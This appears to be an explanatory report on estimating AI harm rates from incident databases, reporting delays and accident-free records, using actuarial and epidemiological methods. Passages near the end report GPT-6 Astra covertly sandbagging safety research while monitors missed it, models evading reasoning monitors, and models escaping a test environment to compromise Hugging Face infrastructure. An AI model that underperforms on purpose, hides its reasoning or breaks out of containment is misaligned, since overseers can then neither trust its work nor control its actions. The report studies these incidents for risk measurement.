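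This estimate assumes that every company's chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. With rough allowances for error, the method gives only a 59% probability that conversations became safer while use grew. Still, the estimate of 4 million conversations is far higher than the 12 entries in the AI Incident Database for the same year. If a bad reply counts as harm, the database is missing almost all cases. Most of those conversations presumably led to no injury, so the gap does not show what fraction of suicides or injuries go unreported.

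### A test against mandatory records

Researchers can check a press-based count directly in California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The press covered those incidents in 565 reports between July 2014 and February 2025. Sean McGregor, one of the co-authors, founded the database.

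While the two records overlap, the database had at most four incidents in any month, and the state had as many as 22 collisions. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.) The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 would mean none. Either count therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other, which is the square of the correlation.

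News can take time to appear, so the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The strongest correlation was 0.199, at a two-month shift, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Delays, which averaged 170 days for these incidents, are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

They next tested whether the two records would at least lead to the same broad judgement. Borrowing from the way health agencies track epidemics, they sorted months into six phases, such as "no evidenced occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated". The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

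κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no self-driving incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were automatically labelled "no evidenced occurrence". California's record never received that label because it had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months the two records agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance, which is better but still poor. The records also differ in coverage, as the database's 75 incidents include some outside California, some Teslas that a human was supervising, and a navigation app that allegedly directed drivers towards wildfires.

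The two records sometimes moved in opposite directions. In October 2023, the driverless taxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its monthly collisions fell from between six and eight to almost none. In the press-based record, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the next six months, though the rise was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a surge in media coverage.

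They also conclude that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. The evidence for this is thin. The database's incidents per million miles fell between December 2020 and November 2024, but a fall that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The mileage also covers only California, while the incidents include some from elsewhere.

### What experts can get from the same data

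Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about human analysis than about algorithms, arguing that experts who know the industry could draw sound conclusions from the same incidents. To demonstrate, they excluded Teslas and incidents outside California, read the remaining reports, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival as a competitor by June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

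This is a reasonable history of self-driving cars in California but weak evidence that a panel of experts would succeed. The researchers did the reading themselves and did not score their answers against the state's data, which the same paper analyses. An algorithm that looks for sudden changes found breaks in the collision data in December 2021 and August 2023, six months before the first Cruise date and two months before the second.

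Their reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so total risk depends mainly on miles driven. They acknowledge that the method therefore detects changes in deployment, not in risk per mile. That could help a regulator decide where to send inspectors, but it would be a poor way to look for signs of catastrophe, because a new AI system could be far more dangerous per use than the last.

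Experts have less data for estimating exposure when nobody controls who uses the technology. For deepfakes, the same team estimated exposure from the number of people who had starred popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Between February and September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest so far, but the risk adjusted for exposure was close to its historical average because the programs had also become more popular. The researchers could not say whether deepfakes had become less risky or the number of stars had grown faster than the number of incidents.

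### Severity grades and headlines

Estimating the tail of a loss distribution requires the size of each loss, in dollars, deaths or some other unit. Incident databases mostly grade the severity of harms instead. These grades are ordinal, so they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. A grade 5 harm is worse than a grade 4 harm, but it could be twice or a thousand times as bad.

Nearly all incidents also receive low grades. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the MIT tracker's ratings, which run from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents had grade 1 and only ten had grade 5. Those ten are the most relevant to catastrophic risk, but because grade 5 has no upper limit, it shows only that the harm was at least a certain size, just as an insurance payment at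 the policy limit shows only a minimum loss.

More sophisticated statistics cannot recover the missing sizes. Giudici and colleagues score each category by how unevenly its incidents are spread across the grades, and suggest that the categories with the highest scores may deserve a closer look. Environmental harm scores highest, at 0.461, because almost all its incidents have the same low grade. The formula gives 0.462 when every incident has the same grade, whichever grade that is. Environmental harm ranks last on their measure of direct severity, and they caution that a high score does not mean greater severity.

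The grades may also measure the wrong thing. Abraham and colleagues found that 72 of their 75 self-driving incidents were in the lowest two of four grades and none was in the highest, "severe". Yet the incidents include fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. The grades came from a field about national security, in which one pedestrian's death may well count as minor. To calculate trends, the researchers gave the four grades weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, which gives an average of 2.4 per incident. Moving those two crashes to "severe" would raise the average to about 3.7.

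RiskNet appears to give analysts a measured tail index for AI harm. Zhang and colleagues report that the sizes of their 54,386 incidents approximately follow a power law with an exponent of about 2.53. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by a constant factor, which is about 34 if this exponent is read in the usual way.

But "size" here means the number of press reports about an incident. Incidents average 4.87 reports, and about 30% have only one. A fake image of a celebrity can produce hundreds of articles, while a biased hiring model that affects thousands of people may produce none. Even if coverage did increase with harm, we would need to know how fast it increased before we could use the exponent to estimate how rare large harms are. If coverage were proportional to harm, harms ten times as large would be 34 times rarer. If it grew only with the square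 root of harm, they would be about six times rarer, and disasters would be far more common.

The power law also fails for the most-reported incidents. About 1,900 incidents have more than 20 reports, and if the pattern continued from there, more than 80 would have over 151, but none does. The largest group has exactly 151 reports, possibly because the method retrieves 150 candidate matches for each article in each of its two searches, and an article plus 150 matches makes 151.

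### What better reporting could repair

Mandatory reporting could raise and stabilize the probability that an incident is reported, as it has for self-driving collisions in California. Most laws on AI incidents are much narrower. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, such as deaths or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within 2 to 15 days, according to Sidhu and colleagues. California's SB 53 covers only developers of the most advanced models, and mainly catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not require the reports to be made public. Such laws might lead to prompt reporting of a first disaster, but they would add little to the record of ordinary harms.

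Companies have a reason not to fill this gap voluntarily. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a company's honest account of how its product hurt someone could become evidence in a lawsuit. He suggests that governments begin with security incidents, where reporting is already familiar and less contentious. He also suggests that companies have their lawyers turn internal incident reports into engineering requirements. That could make products safer, but the incidents would stay out of public view.

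Exposure data may be easier to obtain, because developers can count the conversations and tasks their systems handle. How the harm rate changes over time depends on the unit chosen. If the number of users stays the same but each user's agents do ten times as much work, harms per user could rise tenfold while harms per task stay flat.

Overlap between databases could help estimate how many harms are missing. Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture, which in its simplest form is

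estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) ÷ incidents in both

Suppose database A has 100 incidents, database B has 80, and 40 appear in both. B contains 40% of A's incidents. If the databases find incidents independently, B probably contains about 40% of all incidents, so the total is about 200.

AI incident databases are not independent of one another. The MIT tracker copies its incidents from the AI Incident Database, RiskNet includes that database among its sources, and the OECD monitor probably draws on many of the same news stories. If there were 1,000 harms and newspapers covered 200 of them, two press-based databases could produce the figures above and miss the other 800. A press-based database and a set of hospital records or insurance claims would make a better pair, if someone could match their entries. Missed matches make the overlap look too small and the estimated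 total too large.

### Failures that monitors miss

These repairs help only with failures that somebody notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Customers tend to notice when a service stops working, but silent failures are harder to spot.

OpenAI described such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra discard working solutions and invent obstacles when helping with some safety research. To measure the effect, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and varied only their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, but about 10% when it was to make AI safer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. The drop was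 linked to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI says openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

OpenAI had already reported in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed them to. The same document describes Astra as less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

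An incident log would probably have missed the underperformance too. The model failed on most items under either description, so a failure caused by holding back looked like any other. The difference appeared only when OpenAI compared averages across many matched tasks.

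## Delays between harm and report, and how to correct for them

Many failures that go unnoticed at first are discovered later. Suppose the accountancy firm's AI agent applies the wrong tax rule in March 2025. A tax inspector finds the error in June 2027, the client claims against the firm that September, and the insurer pays in 2029. The reporting lag, the time between a harm and its appearance in the record, is 30 months, and nobody knows about the error for the first 27.

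The delay has three parts. The time from harm to discovery depends on how visible the failure is. The time from discovery to report depends on incentives and legal deadlines, and the time from report to final cost depends on repairs, negotiations and courts. An analyst can measure these separately only if the record includes the date of each event. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate date fields for when the incident happened, when it was detected, when the manufacturer realised it had to report it, and when it made the report.

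The largest losses usually take the longest to reach a final cost, because they are the ones people fight over in court. A young record is therefore likely to understate both the size and the number of its worst losses.

### Why the latest period looks too good

Suppose AI causes 100 harms every month. People report 60 of them in the same month, 30 in the next and 10 in the month after that. At the end of June, the record contains 100 harms for April, 90 for May and 60 for June. Harms seem to have fallen by 40% in two months, although the actual number per month has not changed. By the end of July, June's count will have risen to 90, and July will look unusually safe.

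Actuaries call the 50 missing harms "incurred but not reported" (IBNR). "Incurred" means the harmful event has already happened, so an insurer may owe money that nobody has claimed yet. Insurers have to set money aside for these losses. Many actuaries also use the term for expected increases in the cost of claims already reported.

Growth in AI use makes the problem worse. If use doubles every year and each harm is reported exactly one year after it occurs, this year's reports come from last year's use, which was half as large. Dividing those reports by this year's use gives half the true rate. Allianz points out that losses have historically lagged behind adoption, and warns against taking comfort from the small number of confirmed AI losses. But a safe technology would also produce few claims. To tell safety from delayed reporting, an insurer needs to know how long AI claims usually take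 to arrive.

### The chain ladder

The standard correction, the chain-ladder method, uses the growth in older years' counts to estimate how much a recent year's count will grow. Each row of the invented table below covers the harms that happened in one year. The columns give the total reported by the end of that year, one year later and two years later. The analyst is working at the end of 2025.

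| Year of harm | By the end of that year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| 2024 | 140 | 210 | |
| 2025 | 200 | | |

The latest totals for the three years are 165, 210 and 200, so harms appear to have fallen slightly in 2025. But the 2023 total has had two more years to grow than the 2025 total. The analyst first calculates how much counts grow in each year after the harm:

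growth in the first year = (150 + 210) ÷ (100 + 140) = 1.5

growth in the second year = 165 ÷ 150 = 1.1

Multiplying each incomplete row by the growth it has yet to go through gives the estimated totals:

2024: 210 × 1.1 = 231

2025: 200 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 330

The estimates for the three years are 165, 231 and 330. About 130 of the harms from 2025 are not yet in the record. Correcting for the delay turns an apparent fall of 5% from the previous year into a rise of 43%.

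Even if the growth factors are exactly right and people report harms independently, the final total for 2025 could still fall anywhere between about 300 and 360 by chance. The factors are also uncertain, since the second comes from a single year, and the calculation assumes that no reports arrive after the third column. Actuaries often add a "tail factor" for later reports, which they have to take from similar insurance or choose by judgement.

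The method also assumes that people report harms as quickly as they used to. For harms in 2023, 61% of the eventual reports arrived by the end of that year. Suppose a new law or a wave of news coverage raised that share to 87% in 2025. The true total would then be about 230, the same as in 2024. The table would look the same whether harms had increased or people had reported them faster. With AI, the speed of discovery could also change because the systems behind the 2023 harms are no longer in use.

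### Using a prior estimate when data are young

The chain ladder multiplies the first few reports by a large number, so it multiplies their random fluctuations too. If only 5% of the harms from an AI agent's first month after launch are normally reported by the end of that month, each report adds 20 harms to the estimate.

The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which two American actuaries published in 1972, avoids this by using an estimate made before the reports came in:

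estimated total = reports so far + prior estimate × share still unreported

With a prior estimate of 50 harms, the two methods give the following results.

| Reports so far | Chain ladder | Bornhuetter–Ferguson |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 48.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 50.5 |
| 25 | 500 | 72.5 |

The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate is a weighted average of the chain-ladder result and the prior estimate. Here the chain-ladder result has a weight of 5% and the prior estimate 95%, and the chain-ladder weight grows as more reports arrive. For 2025 in the earlier table, where 61% of reports have arrived, a prior estimate of 250 gives a total of about 298.

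In the first three rows, Bornhuetter–Ferguson is the more sensible method, because one or two reports should not move an estimate from 0 to 40. In the last row it could be badly wrong. If the agent is ten times as harmful as expected, the company should see about 25 early reports, and an estimate of 72.5 is far too low. A good analyst would notice that 25 reports had arrived instead of the expected two or three and would abandon the prior estimate.

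A motor insurer can base its prior estimate on decades of similar policies. For a new kind of AI agent, the estimate might come from the previous model or from an underwriter's judgement. The results would be just as stable, but because of the assumption rather than evidence about the agent.

### Nowcasting

Epidemiologists have the same problem on a scale of days, since outbreak cases reach health agencies late. They correct for this by nowcasting, which means estimating how many cases have occurred so far from incomplete reports. They measure how long past reports took to arrive, then divide each recent day's count by the share of cases normally reported by that point. If a day has 30 cases on record and 60% are normally reported by then, the estimate is 50.

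Abraham and colleagues applied nowcasting to the AI Incident Database in their April 2026 study of self-driving and deepfake incidents. The mean delay was 170 days for self-driving incidents, while the median delay for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day.

A few very long delays can raise a mean without affecting the median, so the two are not directly comparable. The mean delay for recent deepfakes was 17 days, a tenth of the mean for self-driving incidents. The researchers fitted the self-driving delays with a log-normal curve, which has many short delays and a few extremely long ones. If the curve's parameters are in days, like the other delays in the paper, the median is e^2.84, or about 17 days, so a typical self-driving incident surfaces in two or three weeks, but a minority take months or years.

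The researchers corrected the last four months of deepfake data, because 97.7% of recent incidents appear within that time. They multiplied the latest month's count by up to five so that late reports would not look like a fall in deepfakes. For self-driving incidents they corrected the last six months, a period meant to cover 95% of delays. The fitted curve implies that six months covers only about 82%, so the correction may stop too early.

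### Why one correction cannot serve both

Suppose 100 deepfake incidents and 100 self-driving incidents happen in a month, and 90 of the deepfake incidents and 30 of the self-driving incidents are reported by the end of it. An analyst who pools the two types to correct for late reports would multiply both counts by 1.67 (200/120), which gives 150 deepfake incidents and 50 self-driving incidents. The total is right, but deepfake incidents still look three times as common as self-driving incidents.

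Pooling also fails when the mix of incidents changes. If deepfakes become a larger share of the database, the average delay falls even though neither kind of incident is reported any faster. A correction based on the old mix would then be too large for the total as well.

Delays can also change over time within one kind of incident. Before 2019, deepfake incidents often took several years to enter the record because people discovered them in retrospect. A correction based on those delays would greatly exaggerate the number of recent incidents. But the newer delays are short partly because long ones have not had time to occur. The deepfake data end in September 2025, so they cannot include a 2024 incident discovered in 2028. Abraham and colleagues also excluded delays of more than five years and records with impossible dates. They suggest that future work should allow the pattern of delays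 to vary over time.

### Harms that take decades

The delay between harm and report can be much longer than a claims record, as it can be with asbestos. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person inhales the fibres. American use of asbestos peaked in the early 1970s. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people in the United States had filed claims, according to the RAND Corporation. Many of the claims fell under old liability policies that covered harm done while the policy was in force, however late the claim arrived.

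An insurer that applied the chain ladder to its 1950s policies in 1965 would have found very few late claims. None of its older policies had yet been through the later rise in claims, so no growth factor could include that rise. Better evidence came from medical research in the 1960s, when the physician Irving Selikoff and colleagues found high rates of asbestos disease among insulation workers, long before most of the claims arrived.

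For AI chatbots the record is much shorter. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so widespread use goes back only about four years. If AI wrote a security flaw into a company's software in 2024 and nobody exploits it until 2034, today's claims data cannot be used to predict the loss. The same is true of any slow effect of AI companions on children. Nobody knows whether AI causes many harms with such long delays, and four years with few claims are weak evidence that it does not. As with asbestos, following the people who were exposed would probably reveal more than waiting for their claims.

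Harms discovered late may never enter the claims record, because cyber and professional liability policies now usually pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. This protects insurers from claims that arrive decades after the harm, as many asbestos claims did, but it also means there may be no insurer to notify when someone discovers an AI error after the policy has ended.

### Legal deadlines for reporting

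Laws can shorten the time between discovery and report. The main reporting deadlines for AI incidents in the EU, California and New York are as follows.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not on the list of postponed rules, but probably without practical effect until December 2, 2027 |
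| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force since August 2, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

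Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers incident reporting, appears to have taken effect as scheduled on August 2, 2026. The regulation that the European Union adopted that summer to delay parts of the Act does not mention Article 73's starting date, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that dates the regulation does not address stay the same. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* also lists incident reporting as in force.

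But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation postponed the rules that define them. Those rules start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or policing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly later. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Read literally, these provisions mean that the provider of a hiring system on sale today has no duty to report under Article 73.

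The duty on general-purpose models is separate, according to the European Commission's draft guidance (2025). It was not postponed, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

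California's law also covers some events that have not yet hurt anyone. Developers must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls outside a test, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York adopted California's definition in place of an earlier one, which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

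Reporting deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't speed up discovery. A developer that finds a fault three years late and reports it the next day has met its deadline. New deadlines also change how quickly reports arrive, so growth factors from earlier years become unreliable, and new ones take time to calculate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

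### When every entry is zero

If the chain-ladder table counted catastrophes instead of ordinary harms, every entry would be zero, and each growth factor would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A growth factor from another source would not help, because multiplying it by zero would still give an estimate of zero.

The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method would at least produce an estimate. If the analyst's prior estimate was 0.01 catastrophes in 2025 and 39% of reports were still to come, the result would be about 0.004, counting only catastrophes that had already happened but had not been reported. That figure depends entirely on the analyst's 0.01. For a sudden disaster with mass deaths, the unreported share would fall close to zero within days, and so would the estimate, whatever the chance of such a disaster next year.

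## How much a record without a catastrophe can show

A count of zero cannot produce a growth factor, but it can rule out the highest rates, because a very dangerous system would probably have caused a disaster by now. Suppose each use of an AI system has the same probability p of causing a serious failure, and the uses are independent of one another. The probability of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit with 95% confidence, an analyst looks for the value of p that gives such a clean record only a 5% chance:

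(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one per 1,000 uses.

After a billion queries without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per billion. If people send the system a billion queries a day, that record covers only one day of use and cannot rule out an average of three failures a day.

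More generally, the limit on the expected number of future failures is three times the ratio of future use to past use. If use doubles every year, next year's use will be about as large as all earlier use combined. A record with no failures would then be compatible with an expected three failures next year.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If people notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. This hardly matters for mass deaths, but it would matter for an agent that had quietly copied itself to an outside server. Abraham and colleagues attach a similar warning to the first of their six phases, "no evidenced occurrence", which they read as absence of evidence and not as evidence of absence. That is too cautious for events nobody could miss. A long record without them is evidence of absence, and its strength is possible to calculate. (If one fault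 can make millions of uses fail together, those uses amount to something closer to a single trial, and the limit is much weaker.)

### Three quiet years

Many catastrophes would take more than one query. An attack, for example, needs an attacker, materials and time, so it may be better to count years than queries. If catastrophes occur at an average rate of r per year, the probability of T years without one is e^(−rT).

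Suppose AI capable of causing a catastrophe has existed for three years without causing one. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit is one catastrophe per year, which rules out almost none of the rates people consider plausible. The probability of three years without a catastrophe is 97% if the rate is 1% a year and 74% if it is 10%, so the record is only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate (0.97 ÷ 0.74). Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 57%, and someone who was 90% sure of the higher rate would still be 87% sure.

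Excluding a catastrophe rate of 1% a year with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Detecting an increase from 1% to 2% a year with the usual 80% power would take roughly 900 years of records. No AI system will be in use for even a small fraction of that time.

### Systems that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers encountered this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

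Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to verify a very low failure rate by testing. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but testers would still have only one failure from which to estimate the rate.

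AI developers have far more copies than that. A million agents running day and night would accumulate 10 billion hours in just over a year. But most of those hours come after release, when a failure can hurt people, and they count in full as evidence only if the copies fail independently.

Engineers have also tried to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as they fix bugs. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, reaching the flight-safety target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the five other programs, that testing would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

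Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. In tests of one command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability improved less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

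A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the system. After each fix, testers would have to run the software for a long time without failure to regain their earlier confidence. The problem is presumably worse for AI models, because retraining one is a much bigger change than correcting a few lines of code.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could demonstrate ultra-high reliability in complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also recognises that using it to demonstrate very high reliability is extremely difficult.

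### Driving miles and deaths

Self-driving cars are a more favourable case because crashes are common, companies count the miles, and human drivers provide a benchmark. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The times below are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

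| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| A death rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate 20% below human drivers', with 50% power | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The same, with 80% power | 11 billion | about 500 years |
| A death rate 5% below human drivers', with 80% power | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

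The first row comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. The figures in the other rows are much larger because they allow for deaths and require enough of them to measure a rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. The benchmark also changes over time. The human death rate had fallen to 1.09 per 100 million miles from 1.73 in 1994, so a car that was safer than human drivers in one decade might not be safer than those in the next.

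All the rows except the first use the bell curve as an approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes as inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is large for very safe cars. For a car with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 70 million miles at 80% power, but their own first calculation requires 275 million miles even with no deaths. An exact calculation gives such a car a 74% chance of passing after 275 million miles, and a 92% chance after 435 million miles, where the test allows one death. A car much safer than human drivers can therefore be shown to be safer long before 11 billion miles, though not as soon as the formula implies.

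According to Waymo's safety data, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row. They had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar streets. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

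Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, and it does not report them separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance. If nobody had died in a Waymo crash, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. A single death would raise the limit to 1.7. This comparison is rough because the national rate includes motorways and Waymo's comparison excludes them.

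A record with no serious crashes is stronger evidence of safety when it covers more miles. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, its cars drove 67 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 20,000. In Atlanta, its cars drove 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about two. The same calculation gives a 15% chance of having none, so the Atlanta result alone is weak evidence that Waymo is safer.

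Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the Waymo software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the chain of events, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Researchers can study fatal crashes this way without waiting for more of them, but the method covers only crashes that human drivers have already had, so it would not reveal a new kind of crash that only self-driving cars cause.

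### How a prior fills the gap

Dividing zero catastrophes by three years gives an estimated rate of zero, which nobody should use to set a premium. Carpenter and colleagues treat estimates from observed events alone as a naive baseline for AI risk. A Bayesian estimate combines the record with a prior estimate of the rate, much as the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method does. In one convenient version, the prior works like one imaginary catastrophe in some number of imaginary years:

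estimated yearly rate = (1 + catastrophes observed) ÷ (imaginary years + years observed)

An analyst whose prior is a 1% yearly rate uses 100 imaginary years. The table shows how this analyst and two others would revise their estimates if no catastrophe occurred.

| Prior estimate of the yearly rate | After 3 quiet years | After 30 | After 300 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 7.7% | 2.5% | 0.32% |
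| 1% | 0.97% | 0.77% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.0997% | 0.097% | 0.077% |

The highest and lowest estimates initially differ by a factor of 100. After three years without a catastrophe they still differ by a factor of 77, and after 300 years by a factor of four. Over any period that matters to an insurer or regulator, the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

Using a supposedly neutral prior does not avoid this, because two standard ones give estimates that differ by almost a factor of two. After three years without a catastrophe, a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible gives a 25% chance of one in the next year. The Jeffreys prior, which gives low rates more weight, puts the chance at 13%.

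A prior can also be too strong for new evidence to change it much. If a catastrophe happened in the fourth year, the analyst whose estimate began at 0.1% would raise it only to 0.2%.

But priors need not be guesses. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, defends their use in judging self-driving cars. Its author helped re-analyze Kalra and Paddock's problem by asking how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. The post argues that including that prior confidence is more realistic than judging a car only by its accident-free miles, because nobody would develop a self-driving car without extensive precautions.

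Suppose a car's death rate is either 0.2 or 2 per 100 million miles (the numbers here are invented), and design reviews and track tests have made engineers 90% confident that it is the lower rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 98% confident. If they had started from even odds, without the reviews and tests, the same record would make them only 86% confident.

For an AI catastrophe with no precedent, developers have to base their prior estimate of its probability on safety tests, knowledge of the safeguards and judgements about possible scenarios. The estimate is only as good as that evidence, and a record without a catastrophe adds only a little to it and cannot quickly correct a wrong estimate.

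### When old exposure counts less

The calculations so far assume a constant probability of failure. Butler and Finelli point out that if it changes over time, testers need even more data, because they have to estimate a changing quantity instead of a single number. An AI system's probability of failure can change when developers change the model, its tools or its permissions.

Capabilities changed quickly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. The first chatbots mostly wrote text for a person to read and could not have done this, so their billions of uneventful conversations are almost no evidence about how often such a break-in will happen again. Behaviour can also differ from one version to the next, as with GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance.

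An analyst can allow for such changes by counting older exposure only in part. If each year of records counts half as much as the year after it, three quiet years count as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 years, and the upper limit rises from one catastrophe a year to 1.7. Waiting longer barely helps, because the total never reaches two years. Even if each year counted only 10% less than the year after it, the total would never exceed ten years, far short of the 300 quiet years needed to exclude a rate of 1% a year.

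There is a good case against discounting old data too heavily, because successive models often share training methods, data and safeguards. Treating each model as entirely new would discard most of the record. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, partly because splitting them would reduce statistical power. It adds that recent miles dominate the total because its fleet has grown quickly. Recent use dominates the record for AI in general too, although rapid growth also means more future use in which something could go wrong.

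Waymo's results give this approach some support. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's own figure for 271 million miles is 82%. The two studies used different methods, but the improvement seems to have held over many more miles.

Partial pooling is a compromise between using all the old data and using none. Suppose a new model has handled 10 million tasks without a serious failure and its predecessor handled 100 million. The new model's record alone gives an upper limit of 30 failures per 100 million tasks. Counting the predecessor's tasks in full lowers the limit to 2.7. If each old task counts as 0.3 of a new one, the limit is 7.5.

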